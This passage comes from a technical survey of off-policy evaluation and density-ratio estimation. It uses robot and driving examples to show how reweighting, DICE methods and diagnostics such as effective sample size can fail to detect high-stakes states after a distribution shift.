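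One way to detect the difference is to evaluate each policy twice, with and without a small chance of a random action at every step. By the performance-difference lemma, the fall in value is approximately proportional to the policy's total expected stakes. This doesn't show which states are high-stakes, and the fall may be too small to measure given the noise in the two estimates.

To find the high-stakes states, the evaluator needs estimated action values to calculate each state's action gap. Fitted Q evaluation provides these estimates, as does a doubly robust method whose model estimates Q. Importance sampling doesn't provide them when it estimates only the average return.

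The doubly robust guarantee does not extend to this gap. In the safe-action example, a random action is worth 0.5 and the target policy 0.9, so the true gap is 0.4. The wrong model predicts 0.5 for both actions, which makes the estimated gap zero. With correct weights, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value still averages 0.9. The weights correct this average without changing the model, so an evaluator could estimate the policy's value accurately and still identify no high-stakes states.

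Estimators can also help by reporting more than an average return. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the distribution of returns as well as their mean, which could reveal a small chance of disaster behind a good average. Koul (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, proposes tests in which an estimator compares policies from particular states and reports its confidence in each comparison. This is closer to what an overseer worried about the ramp needs to know, though the answer still depends on whether the records contain any information about the ramp.

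### When the environment changes too

Standard OPE corrects for a change of policy and assumes that the environment stays the same. Taufiq and colleagues make the assumption explicit for a single decision. They write the distributions of the old and new data with the same probabilities for the circumstances and for the outcome of each action, so that the two distributions differ only in the policy. In longer episodes, the assumption is what cancels the starting and transition probabilities from the importance weights. If the environment does change, the full ratio for a trajectory is

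[p_new(s₀)/p_old(s₀)] × Πₜ [π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ)] × [p_new(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)/p_old(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)]

and ordinary importance sampling includes only the middle factor.

The two imaginary driving cities show how large an error this omission can cause. If the car uses the same policy in both, every action ratio is 1, so importance sampling returns the average of the old records. With enough data from the training city, the estimate is 99.5 and the evaluator has no statistical reason to doubt it, but the policy's value in the icier city is 50.

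Some changes of environment need only a small adjustment. When the initial states shift, a model of the policy's action values remains valid, so the evaluator can average it over the new starting states. In the driving example, a trip is worth 100 on dry roads and −400 on ice. In the new city, 90 per cent of trips are on dry roads and 10 per cent are on ice, so the average is 50. However, the evaluator has to estimate the −400 from old data in which only one trip in a thousand was on ice. When the reward changes, the evaluator can rescore the old records if they include the events that now count. Standard OPE can handle a change in how the policy is implemented if the evaluator knows the new action probabilities. It can also handle an observation fault, but only if the evaluator can work out how the fault changes the agent's actions in each underlying state.

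A change in dynamics is harder to correct for than a change in policy. If a road becomes more slippery, the action ratios remain correct, but the next states were recorded on the old surface. Correcting them requires the ratio of new to old transition probabilities at every step, and the old records contain no information about the new probabilities.

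## Correcting for the shift with density ratios

When a shift makes some states more common and others rarer, an evaluator can reweight the old records state by state. The weight is the density ratio

w(s) = d_deploy(s)/d_train(s)

where d_train and d_deploy are the occupancies in training and at deployment. For any quantity f(s) that depends only on the state, d_train cancels:

Σₛ d_train(s) w(s) f(s) = Σₛ d_deploy(s) f(s)

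A weighted average over training data therefore equals the plain average at deployment. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of the ratio to Shimodaira's work in 2000. In prediction, the method multiplies each training example's squared error by the ratio. Under covariate shift, the average of these weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the error on the new inputs.

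For the delivery robot, whose trips now often start at an icy ramp, the weights are easy to work out:

| State | Density ratio | Expected stakes in training | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Crossing | 0.20/0.199 ≈ 1.005 | 0.398 | 0.40 |
| Icy ramp | 0.20/0.001 = 200 | 0.10 | 20 |

The last column matches the true deployment figures, so the ramp moves from second place to first. Out of 10,000 training steps, the ten on the ramp now count as 2,000. The ramp's action gap is still estimated from only those ten steps, and any error in it now counts 200 times as much.

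### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In practice the evaluator has samples from the two distributions, not the occupancies themselves. Estimating each occupancy separately and then dividing is risky. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) points out that division amplifies errors where the denominator is close to zero, which is where the weights are largest.

A classifier avoids the division. The evaluator pools equal numbers of training and deployment states and trains the classifier to predict which source each state came from. The ideal classifier gives a state the probability

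P(s) = d_deploy(s)/[d_deploy(s) + d_train(s)] = w(s)/[1 + w(s)]

of coming from deployment, so the ratio equals the odds, P(s)/[1 − P(s)]. If the two samples differ in size, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the number of training states divided by the number of deployment states.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, write the classifier's usual training loss directly in terms of the estimated ratio ŵ:

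−Σₛ d_deploy(s) log[ŵ(s)/(1 + ŵ(s))] − Σₛ d_train(s) log[1/(1 + ŵ(s))]

Setting the derivative for a single state to zero gives d_deploy(s)/ŵ(s) = d_train(s), so the minimum is at the true ratio, ŵ(s) = d_deploy(s)/d_train(s). Some other classification losses recover the ratio only up to an unknown constant factor.

High classification accuracy is poor evidence that the largest weights are right. On the ramp, the correct probability is 200/201, or about 0.995. A prediction of 0.995 gives a weight of 199, and a prediction of 0.999 gives a weight of 999. Both predictions would count as excellent classification, but the ramp's expected stakes would be 19.9 with the first and 99.9 with the second. In the corridor, where the correct probability is 0.429, an error of 0.004 changes the weight by less than 2 per cent.

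### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods fit the ratio without a classifier. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a standard one, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, which minimises the squared error of the weights over the training distribution:

Σₛ d_train(s) [ŵ(s) − w(s)]² = Σₛ d_train(s) ŵ(s)² − 2 Σₛ d_train(s) w(s) ŵ(s) + Σₛ d_train(s) w(s)²

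The true ratio w is unknown, but d_train(s) w(s) is just d_deploy(s), so the middle sum is an average of ŵ over deployment samples. The last sum doesn't depend on ŵ. The evaluator can therefore minimise

½ E_train[ŵ(s)²] − E_deploy[ŵ(s)]

using samples alone. For the ramp, this is ½ × 0.001 × ŵ² − 0.2ŵ, which is lowest at ŵ = 200.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) chooses weights ŵ(s) that bring the reweighted training distribution as close as possible to the deployment distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, it maximises the average of log ŵ(s) over deployment samples while requiring the weights to average 1 over training samples.

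### Relative ratios and the theory of unbounded weights

Classical theory for direct fitting generally assumes that the ratio has an upper limit. One way to guarantee a limit is to put a mixture of both distributions in the denominator:

φ(s) = d_deploy(s)/[α d_deploy(s) + (1 − α) d_train(s)]

This relative density ratio, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2013, never exceeds 1/α. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses α = ½ to compare generated data with real data. The ratio φ then lies between 0 and 2, and its denominator is positive wherever its numerator is. It is also twice the ideal classifier's probability, so on the ramp it is about 1.99.

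The relative ratio is useful for finding out where two distributions differ, but it is the wrong weight for correcting an average. If the evaluator applied it to the robot's training data, the expected stakes would be 0.07 in the corridor, 0.40 at the crossing and 0.20 on the ramp, which leaves the crossing in first place. The evaluator has to convert it back:

w(s) = (1 − α)φ(s)/[1 − αφ(s)]

Converting a relative ratio back to an ordinary density ratio makes the weight sensitive to small changes in the estimate again. With α = ½, a relative ratio of 1.99 becomes a weight of 199, and one of 1.998 becomes a weight of 999.

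Liu, Fan and colleagues control this by adding a cap between the two steps:

1. Estimate φ from samples of both distributions.
2. Cap the estimate so that the weight it implies cannot exceed a limit D.
3. Convert the capped estimate back to w.

The limit D rises with the number of samples, n, so the method can eventually estimate a ratio that has no upper bound. Their theorem requires two things. The training average of wᵐ must be finite for some m above 2, and φ must be sufficiently smooth, which a number ι of at least ½ measures. Then, with high probability, the root-mean-square error of the weights over the training distribution is at most a constant times

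n^−[(ι/(2ι + 1)) × (1 − 4/m)]

The bound shrinks with more data only if m can exceed 4. A ratio can meet this condition and still be unbounded. For example, if training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs have density −log x, the ratio goes to infinity near zero, but every positive power of it has a finite average. With ι = ½, the bound then falls roughly as n^−¼, so halving it takes about 16 times as many samples.

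Liu, Fan and colleagues also show that a predictor using the estimated weights can learn at nearly the best possible rate, the same as with known weights, if the average of wᵐ is finite for every m. At ι = ½, the number of unlabelled samples used to estimate the ratio must then grow at least as fast as the square of the number of labelled samples.

These guarantees hold only for very large samples. With ι = ½, 95 per cent confidence and a kernel (the method's measure of similarity between inputs) with a maximum of 1, the theorem's condition on n requires at least about 1.2 million samples from each distribution. The theorem also assumes independent samples, whereas consecutive steps of a robot's trip are closely related.

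### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

When two distributions are very different, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of the ratio. Rhodes and colleagues therefore build a chain of intermediate distributions from p₀ to pₘ and multiply the ratios between neighbours:

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ)

For continuous data, they make each intermediate sample by blending one sample from each end:

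xₖ = √(1 − αₖ²) x₀ + αₖ xₘ

where αₖ rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. They then train a classifier for each neighbouring pair. Each of these tasks is harder than separating the two ends, which forces the classifier to learn the ratio more precisely.

If the ramp's ratio of 200 were split into four equal steps, each step would have a ratio of about 3.76 and a correct probability of 0.79. If all four probabilities were off by 0.004 in the same direction, the final weight would change by about 10 per cent, whereas an error of that size with one classifier changed it fivefold. But the chain can't make up for having only ten training steps on the ramp, because every intermediate data set has the same shortage.

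In one demonstration, Rhodes and colleagues used 10,000 samples from a very narrow bell curve and a bell curve a million times as wide. A single classifier with one adjustable parameter and the correct form gave a very inaccurate estimate of the density ratio. With the same samples, a chain with three intermediate data sets was almost exactly right. The method requires each classifier to estimate ratios for inputs unlike those it trained on. This caused no trouble in their experiments, but they think it needs more analysis.

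*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) makes the steps infinitely small. A network learns how fast the log density changes along the path, rather than learning many separate ratios, and adding up these changes gives the log of the whole ratio. Yu, Klami and colleagues found a simpler objective that trains such a network several times faster, with similar or better accuracy (*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, 2025).

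### Marginalised importance sampling

All these estimators need samples from deployment, but none exist before a policy runs. The evaluator has records from the behaviour policy b, the target policy's action probabilities and usually some starting states. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate the ratio from these using the structure of the Markov decision process.

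Let w(s) = d^π(s)/d^b(s) be the ratio of the two policies' occupancies in the same environment, and let ρ(s,a) = π(a|s)/b(a|s) be the action ratio. Then

J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ d^b(s) b(a|s) w(s) ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

Marginalised importance sampling multiplies each recorded reward by one state weight and one action ratio, however late in the trajectory the reward came. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies it by the action ratios of every step so far. At step t, the average of these products over all the trajectories that reach the same state and action equals the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching that state and action. The expected reward depends only on the current state and action, so replacing each product with this average removes the variation between different routes there without introducing bias.

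Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate the gain with an agent that moves around a circle. The behaviour policy moves clockwise 90 per cent of the time, the target policy moves anticlockwise 90 per cent of the time, and the agent is equally likely to start anywhere. Both policies visit every position equally often, so w(s) = 1 everywhere and the weight equals the action ratio, which is either 9 or 1/9. This weight has a variance of about 7 at every step, whereas the product of ten action ratios has a variance of about 1.2 billion.

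Usually w is unknown, but it must satisfy an equation that the evaluator can check against the records. Substituting d^π(s) = w(s) d^b(s) and π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) b(a|s) into the equation for occupancy, which adds up the ways of arriving in each state, gives the flow identity:

w(s') d^b(s') = (1 − γ) p(s₀ = s') + γ Σₛ,ₐ w(s) ρ(s,a) [d^b(s) b(a|s) p(s'|s,a)]

The term in square brackets is the discounted frequency of steps from s to s' through action a in the records. The evaluator can estimate it by counting, without a model of the environment, which leaves w as the only unknown. The identity links each state's weight to the weights one step earlier, so it doesn't require multiplying action ratios over a whole trajectory.

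Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, where at each step it either stays or turns onto a ramp. From the ramp, it always returns to the corridor. The behaviour policy turns onto the ramp one time in ten and the target policy half the time, so turning has an action ratio of 5. No trips start on the ramp, so the flow identity there reduces to w(ramp) = 5 w(corridor). With γ = 0.99, the corridor accounts for about 91 per cent of the discounted time in the records and the ramp for 9 per cent. The weights must average 1 over that time, so w(corridor) is about 0.74 and w(ramp) is about 3.68.

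With a large state space, the records may never contain two arrivals at exactly the same state, so the evaluator cannot check the identity one state at a time. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead multiply the identity by a test function f(s') and sum over all states, which gives an average they can estimate. They then look for the weights that minimize the largest violation across many test functions. If the data are unlimited and the test functions include the target policy's value function, the largest violation is an upper limit on the error in the policy's estimated value.

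The method generally beat weighted importance sampling in tests on a taxi grid with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. On the taxi grid, it became more accurate as trajectories grew longer, while importance sampling became less accurate.

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, treat episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. They begin with the recorded starting states and use the action ratios to estimate how often the target policy would move from each state to the next. Repeating this gives its state distribution at every step, and dividing by the recorded distribution gives the weights. With enough episodes, the mean squared error is at most

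(4/n) τₐ τₛ (Hσ² + H³R²)

where n is the number of episodes, τₐ and τₛ are the largest action and state ratios, σ² is the largest variance of a reward and R is the largest expected reward. If the ratios stay the same, doubling the length of the episodes multiplies this limit by at most eight, whereas the variance of ordinary importance sampling can grow exponentially. A state ratio of 200 still multiplies the limit by 200. The method also relies on seeing the states. Ordinary importance sampling can work without that.

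A value model can reduce the bias from imperfect weights. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combines the weights and a value model in a doubly robust estimator. Its bias is an average, over the recorded states, of the weight's error multiplied by the value model's error. The value model's error is measured by how far its value for a state differs from the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On a rarely visited ramp, both the weights and the value model are likely to be poor.

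### The DICE family

The method of Liu, Tang and colleagues requires records from a single, known behaviour policy, but in practice records often come from several policies, some of them unknown. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement by estimating the ratio for state-action pairs, w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), where D is the set of records. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.

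They start from the same least-squares objective as direct fitting:

½ E_D[x(s,a)²] − E_π[x(s,a)]

It is lowest when x is the true ratio, but the second average requires state-action pairs from the target policy, which has never run. Nachum and colleagues get round this by writing x in terms of another function, ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')]

where s' is the next state and a' is an action from the target policy. When they average x over the target policy's occupancy, the later values of ν cancel, as in the proof of the performance-difference lemma, and leave

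E_π[x(s,a)] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

The evaluator can estimate the right-hand side from starting states and the target policy's actions. The objective becomes

½ E_D[(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')])²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

and at its minimum, ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')] is the density ratio. The behaviour policy's probabilities do not appear anywhere.

The objective squares an average over possible next states, but each record contains only one of them. Squaring the noisy value from that one state gives a biased result when the environment is random. Nachum and colleagues solve this by training a second function in opposition to ν, and at the solution this function equals the ratio. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to problems without discounting, where the substitution for x fails.

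Training two functions against each other can be difficult. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup wrote in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021) that the leading marginalised methods relied on complex optimisation tricks and succeeded mostly on toy problems. They calculated the ratio from the target policy's successor representation, a prediction of which states and actions will follow, and tested this on Atari games and simulated robots.

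A recent alternative, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, 2026), solves a series of fitting problems much as fitted Q evaluation does. It first estimates two ordinary density ratios, both relative to the recorded state-action pairs. One is for the target policy's starting pairs, and the other is for recorded next states paired with actions from the target policy. The evaluator can sample both kinds of pair, so a classifier can estimate both ratios.

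### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting changes only how much each record counts. As in other off-policy evaluation, the evaluator must assume that the environment stays the same and that the records include every relevant part of the state to predict a new policy's value from old records. The records also need support wherever the new policy goes, a condition that *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) calls absolute continuity. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) imposes the same condition when estimating an agent's return from other policies' trajectories. The evaluator also needs either deployment samples or the starting states and action probabilities from which to calculate the ratio.

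An evaluator who wants to identify high-stakes states needs more than this, because the action gaps must also be right:

| What changes | Average reward | Action gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial states | State ratios correct it | The old gaps still hold |
| Action probabilities | State and action ratios correct it | Need new action values |
| Transition dynamics | Ratios from deployment samples can correct it, but the flow identity cannot | Need new action values |
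| Rewards | Needs new scores for the old records | Need new action values |

The dynamics row may be surprising. If the robot has already run on a new surface, the states and actions it recorded there reflect the new dynamics. A ratio fitted to those samples gives the right average reward, as long as each state-action pair still earns the same expected reward. The flow identity gives the wrong ratio because its transition counts come from the old surface. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) therefore assumes that the evaluator can collect data on the agent's behaviour in the target environment, then combines the estimated ratio with a simulator.

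Even a perfect ratio does not update the action values. Suppose that at the crossing the robot can take a safe route worth 90 or a route over the ramp worth 86. If it always takes the safe route, its action gap is 90 minus the average of the two values, 88, which is 2. The ramp then becomes more slippery, and the value of the second route falls to 66. The average falls to 78, so the gap rises to 12. With an occupancy of 0.2, the expected stakes at the crossing are now 2.4, but reweighting the old gap gives 0.4. An evaluator who checked only what happens immediately after each action at the crossing would miss the change, because it happens later, on the ramp.

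When only the rewards change, the scores must be recomputed but the weights can be reused. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that one set of occupancy ratios can be used to evaluate a policy under several reward functions.

### Target shift

The covariate shift assumption fails when black ice looks like a wet road to the car's camera, but ice may still produce the same range of images in both cities. Under target shift, the distribution of inputs given the outcome, p(x|y), stays the same while the distribution of outcomes, p(y), changes. The density ratio then depends only on the outcome:

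η(y) = p_deploy(y)/p_train(y)

The evaluator can estimate this without knowing any outcomes at deployment. Suppose a detector gives a warning on 80 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones, and that 0.1 per cent of roads were icy in training. In the new city, it gives a warning on 17 per cent of roads. If q is the share of icy roads there,

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.17

so q = 0.1. Training records on ice should have a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, and those on dry roads a weight of 0.9/0.999 ≈ 0.90. A warning meant a 0.8 per cent chance of ice in the old city and means a 47 per cent chance in the new one.

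The calculation is more sensitive to measurement error when the inputs distinguish the outcomes poorly. If the detector gave a warning on 11 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones, and 10 per cent of roads in the new city were icy, the overall warning rate there would be 10.1 per cent. An error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate could move the estimated share of icy roads to zero or 20 per cent.

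Liu and Guo study outcomes that can take any value in a range, such as stopping distance. They use n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, and their method relies on the relation

p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) = ∫ η(y) p_train(y|x) dy

Many functions η may satisfy this equation. Liu and Guo assume that the true ratio is smooth in a particular sense, measured by ι > 0, and has no component that cannot be determined from the inputs. Given enough data, the error of their estimate is then, with high probability, at most a constant times n^−[ι/(2ι + 2)], the best rate possible under these assumptions. At ι = 1, the rate is n^−¼. Their measure of error limits the error at every outcome, not only on average.

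Liu and Guo also prove that a predictor trained with the estimated weights can learn at the best possible rate if the sample used to estimate the ratio is large enough. When ι = 1, the size of that sample must be at least the square of the size of the predictor's training sample. They call the general condition somewhat stringent because both samples need costly labels. Their guarantee also assumes target shift. If slush in the new city changes how ice looks to the camera, p(x|y) has changed too, and the weights will be wrong however much data the evaluator collects.

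## How off-policy estimates and density ratios fail

Reweighting can make each old record of the icy ramp count 200 times, but only if such records exist. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, sort the failures of reweighting into three levels by comparing recorded trajectories with those at deployment. Support is missing when deployment can produce trajectories that the process behind the records never could. Overlap is thin when the records could contain every deployment trajectory, but the density ratio has no upper limit. The two distributions are singular when they have essentially no trajectories in common, so no ratio exists. Of the three, more data helps only with thin overlap, and often very slowly. Wrong models and unrecorded causes can ruin an estimate even when the overlap is good.

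### Missing support

Suppose the delivery robot's old policy never turned onto the ramp, and its new policy spends 20 per cent of the time there. The action ratio for that turn would have a zero in its denominator. Importance sampling never computes this ratio, because no record contains the turn, so the estimate leaves out the ramp. With the same action gaps as before, the reweighted expected stakes approach 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 as records accumulate, while the true figure is 20.46.

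If the evaluator has some deployment samples from the ramp, a method that fits the ratio directly will still produce a weight for the ramp. In least-squares fitting, the ramp contributes only −0.2ŵ to the objective, which keeps falling as ŵ grows, so the fitted weight depends on the limits built into the model. Chen and colleagues describe such results as extrapolation rather than estimation. The weight doesn't affect the average, because the average includes no ramp records for it to multiply.

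A gap at one step affects more trajectories as episodes get longer. If the new policy has a 1 per cent chance at every step of making a move that the old one never made, 63 per cent of its 100-step trajectories contain such a move, and 99 per cent of its 500-step trajectories do. Chen and colleagues state that a single gap makes the two trajectory distributions singular, but their argument shows only that the ratio fails for trajectories that contain such a move. The other 37 per cent of the 100-step trajectories still have an ordinary ratio.

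Chen and colleagues warn against treating missing support as only high variance. Capping the weights will make the estimates vary less, but around the wrong value. The opposite mistake is to give up on a point estimate when the records contain enough information for one.

### Thin overlap and long episodes

The ramp's ratio of 200 is large but bounded, so it isn't thin overlap in Chen and colleagues' strict sense. But with a realistic number of samples, it causes much the same trouble, as does a long product of modest ratios.

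Take the earlier example in which the behaviour policy chooses the safe action half the time and the target policy chooses it 90 per cent of the time. Each step has a weight of 1.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

E_b[ρ²] = 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

If the steps are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so over T steps

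E_b[(ρ₀ρ₁ … ρ_T₋₁)²] = 1.64^T

This second moment is about 20,000 after 20 steps and about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. The variance is 1 less. An evaluator would need about 2 million trajectories of 20 steps, or 5.5 trillion of 50 steps, to estimate even the average weight, whose true value must be 1, with a standard error of 0.1. Real steps are rarely independent, but Chen and colleagues note that the growth is still exponential for Markov chains whose state quickly becomes nearly independent of where they started.

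In practice, the estimate is usually far too low. A typical 50-step record contains 25 safe actions and has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹², whereas the target policy would typically take the safe action about 45 times. Records with 45 or more safe actions carry 62 per cent of the total weight, but only one record in 475 million has that many. The average weight in a sample of a few thousand records will therefore almost always be close to zero.

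The variance somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. More than half of the second moment at 50 steps comes from one sequence, 50 safe actions in a row, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is roughly e^D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio under the target distribution. In this example it is

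D = T × (0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2) ≈ 0.368T

which gives about 1,600 trajectories for 20 steps and about 100 million for 50. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced this rule of thumb with an exact condition. Draw a case from the target distribution and divide its weight by the sample size. The estimate converges if and only if the result tends to zero. A trajectory with 45 safe actions out of 50 has a weight of about 98 million, so the sample has to be much larger than that.

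### Unstable ratios in a language model

A similar problem occurs when developers train language models to use tools over many turns. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generates a batch of text with one version of the model and reuses it for several updates, so the later updates learn from an older policy's data. PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction the update favours.

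*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy et al., 2026) examines a failed run that trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. Between about steps 250 and 300, the share of valid tool calls collapsed, the updates became enormous and the success rate fell. Shortly before, at steps 243 and 247, the ratios had varied widely on formatting symbols such as angle brackets. The model needs these symbols to call the tool, though they matter little to its reasoning. The estimates of each action's advantage also became erratic in this period, so the run doesn't establish that the ratios caused the failure.

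The researchers then gave all the tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This shrank the updates by several orders of magnitude, although occasional spikes and sharp drops in performance remained. The geometric mean also differs from the true ratio for the turn, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 100 tokens is 5 per cent more likely under the new policy, the whole turn is about 130 times as likely, but the geometric mean gives it a weight of 1.05.

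Clipping also biases the update by removing part of it. Li and colleagues found that this bias tended to grow with the size of the updates. Their final method shrinks an update when clipping has removed a lot from it. Averaged over three runs, it avoided collapse on two sets of search questions. These changes suit training because biased updates can still improve the model, but an evaluator who used the same weights to predict a return would get a biased estimate.

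### A healthy-looking sample without the ramp

Evaluators often judge a set of weights by its effective sample size,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 independent training samples for the delivery robot, and knows the true density ratio and the true action gap for each. The ramp has a training occupancy of 0.001, so the chance that no sample comes from the ramp is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Beh and colleagues give the general rule: if the sample size multiplied by the probability of a rare set tends to c, the chance of missing the set entirely tends to e^−c. Here c is 1. The results depend almost entirely on how many ramp samples turn up:

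| Ramp samples | Chance | Estimated stakes (true value 20.46) | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 984 |
| 1 | 37% | 20.5 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 2 | 18% | 40.5 | 1.20 | 18 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60 or more | 1.40 or more | usually about 16 |

With one ramp sample, the estimate is almost exactly right, even though the effective sample size is only 25. The effective sample size is nearly perfect when there are no ramp samples, but the estimate is then about 44 times too low. An evaluator who trusted only results with a high effective sample size would therefore keep the worst ones. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval doesn't reveal the error either, since without a ramp sample it runs from about 0.41 to 0.51, far below the true value.

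The mean weight does reveal the problem. True density ratios average 1 over the training distribution, but the sample mean here is 0.80, about 60 estimated standard errors too low. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that the mean is close to 1, alongside the effective sample size and the confidence interval. If the evaluator self-normalises, dividing by the sum of the weights as in weighted importance sampling, the estimate becomes 0.58 and this check no longer detects the problem, because normalised weights average 1 in every sample.

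Even without normalisation, the mean weight measures how much deployment occupancy the sample misses, not how much is at stake there. Suppose the ramp took up only 0.5 per cent of deployment time but had an action gap of 1,000. A sample without the ramp would omit 5 units of expected stakes, but the mean weight would still be about 0.995.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) uses a more general property of the true ratio. For any function of the state, the training average weighted by the true ratio must equal the deployment average. If the function is 1 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, the weighted training average is 0 for the sample without ramp states, while the deployment average is about 0.2. This check requires deployment samples, and the evaluator has to think of testing the ramp. The paper imposes such equations while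 fitting the ratio, which can improve the fit, but the imposed equations can then no longer serve as independent checks.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain why the effective sample size is an unreliable diagnostic. In principle, it compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from samples drawn directly from the target distribution, so it depends on the quantity being estimated. The formula approximates this comparison using only the weights. Its value can't fall below 1 even when the true variance is infinite, and it ignores where the samples are. One of their examples estimates the probability that a standard normal variable lies further than some distance from zero. There is no shift, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the actual number of samples. Yet the relative error grows without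 limit as the distance increases. At a distance of 4, with 1,000 samples, the standard error is about four times the true probability.

One suggested fix is to include the quantity of interest in the weights, which for the robot means multiplying each weight by the action gap before applying the formula. With one ramp sample, the result is 1.05, which correctly shows that the estimate depends on a single record. With no ramp samples, it is 262, which is still far too reassuring.

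Estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an estimate will probably pass a test based on it by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the two distributions are. Small estimated variance is necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient.

Pooling records from several old policies doesn't necessarily fix this. Mousavi and Elvira (2026) point out in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* that the weights on samples drawn from several distributions can look well balanced when most of those distributions cover the same region. If ten old policies all avoid the ramp, pooling their records is little better than using the records from one.

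### The density chasm

The evaluator in the ramp example had the true ratios. Estimating them with a classifier adds another source of error. When two distributions are far apart, nearly every sample is easy to classify, so the loss hardly changes when the estimated ratio does. Rhodes and colleagues call this problem the density chasm, and they built their chains of intermediate distributions to overcome it.

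In their experiments, the problem appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms. In the safe-action example, a classifier comparing whole trajectories would reach that divergence at 55 steps. The robot's shift between states is only 0.9 nats, so its problem is too few ramp samples rather than a chasm.

Rhodes and colleagues attribute the error to finite data, since in their test with two bell curves the classifier had the right form and a grid search ruled out poor optimisation. Over the range they tested, exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. Other common loss functions had the same problem.

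The density chasm, a large gap between the two distributions, is still a common explanation for poor ratio estimates, according to *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026). Chains of intermediate distributions help, but continuous versions often need computationally intensive numerical integration. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid this by approximating the whole path in one step. In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) follow the log ratio along a single simulated path from data to noise. Their derivation assumes that the two distributions have the same support, so it does not solve the problem of missing records.

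Xu and colleagues, in their work on relative density ratios, cite numerical evidence that classifier-based ratios can be severely biased when the samples differ in size or overlap poorly. Someone about to deploy an agent will often face both problems, with years of old logs and only a few hours of deployment data.

Collecting more old records doesn't remove an error in the ratio itself. Enabe and Provasi split the error of a weighted average into two parts:

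Σₛ d_train(s) [w(s) − ŵ(s)] f(s) + (sampling error)

Averaging over more records shrinks the sampling error, but the sum on the left shrinks only if the estimated ratio ŵ gets closer to the true one.

### Singular trajectory distributions

Two processes can visit the same places and still have no trajectories in common. Chen and colleagues' standard example is a pair of diffusions (continuous random motions) with different noise strengths. Suppose a robot's position wobbles at random, and each wobble is 10 per cent larger on a new surface. An observer can infer almost nothing about which surface the robot is on from a single position reading, but can infer more from a series of readings by estimating the size of the wobble.

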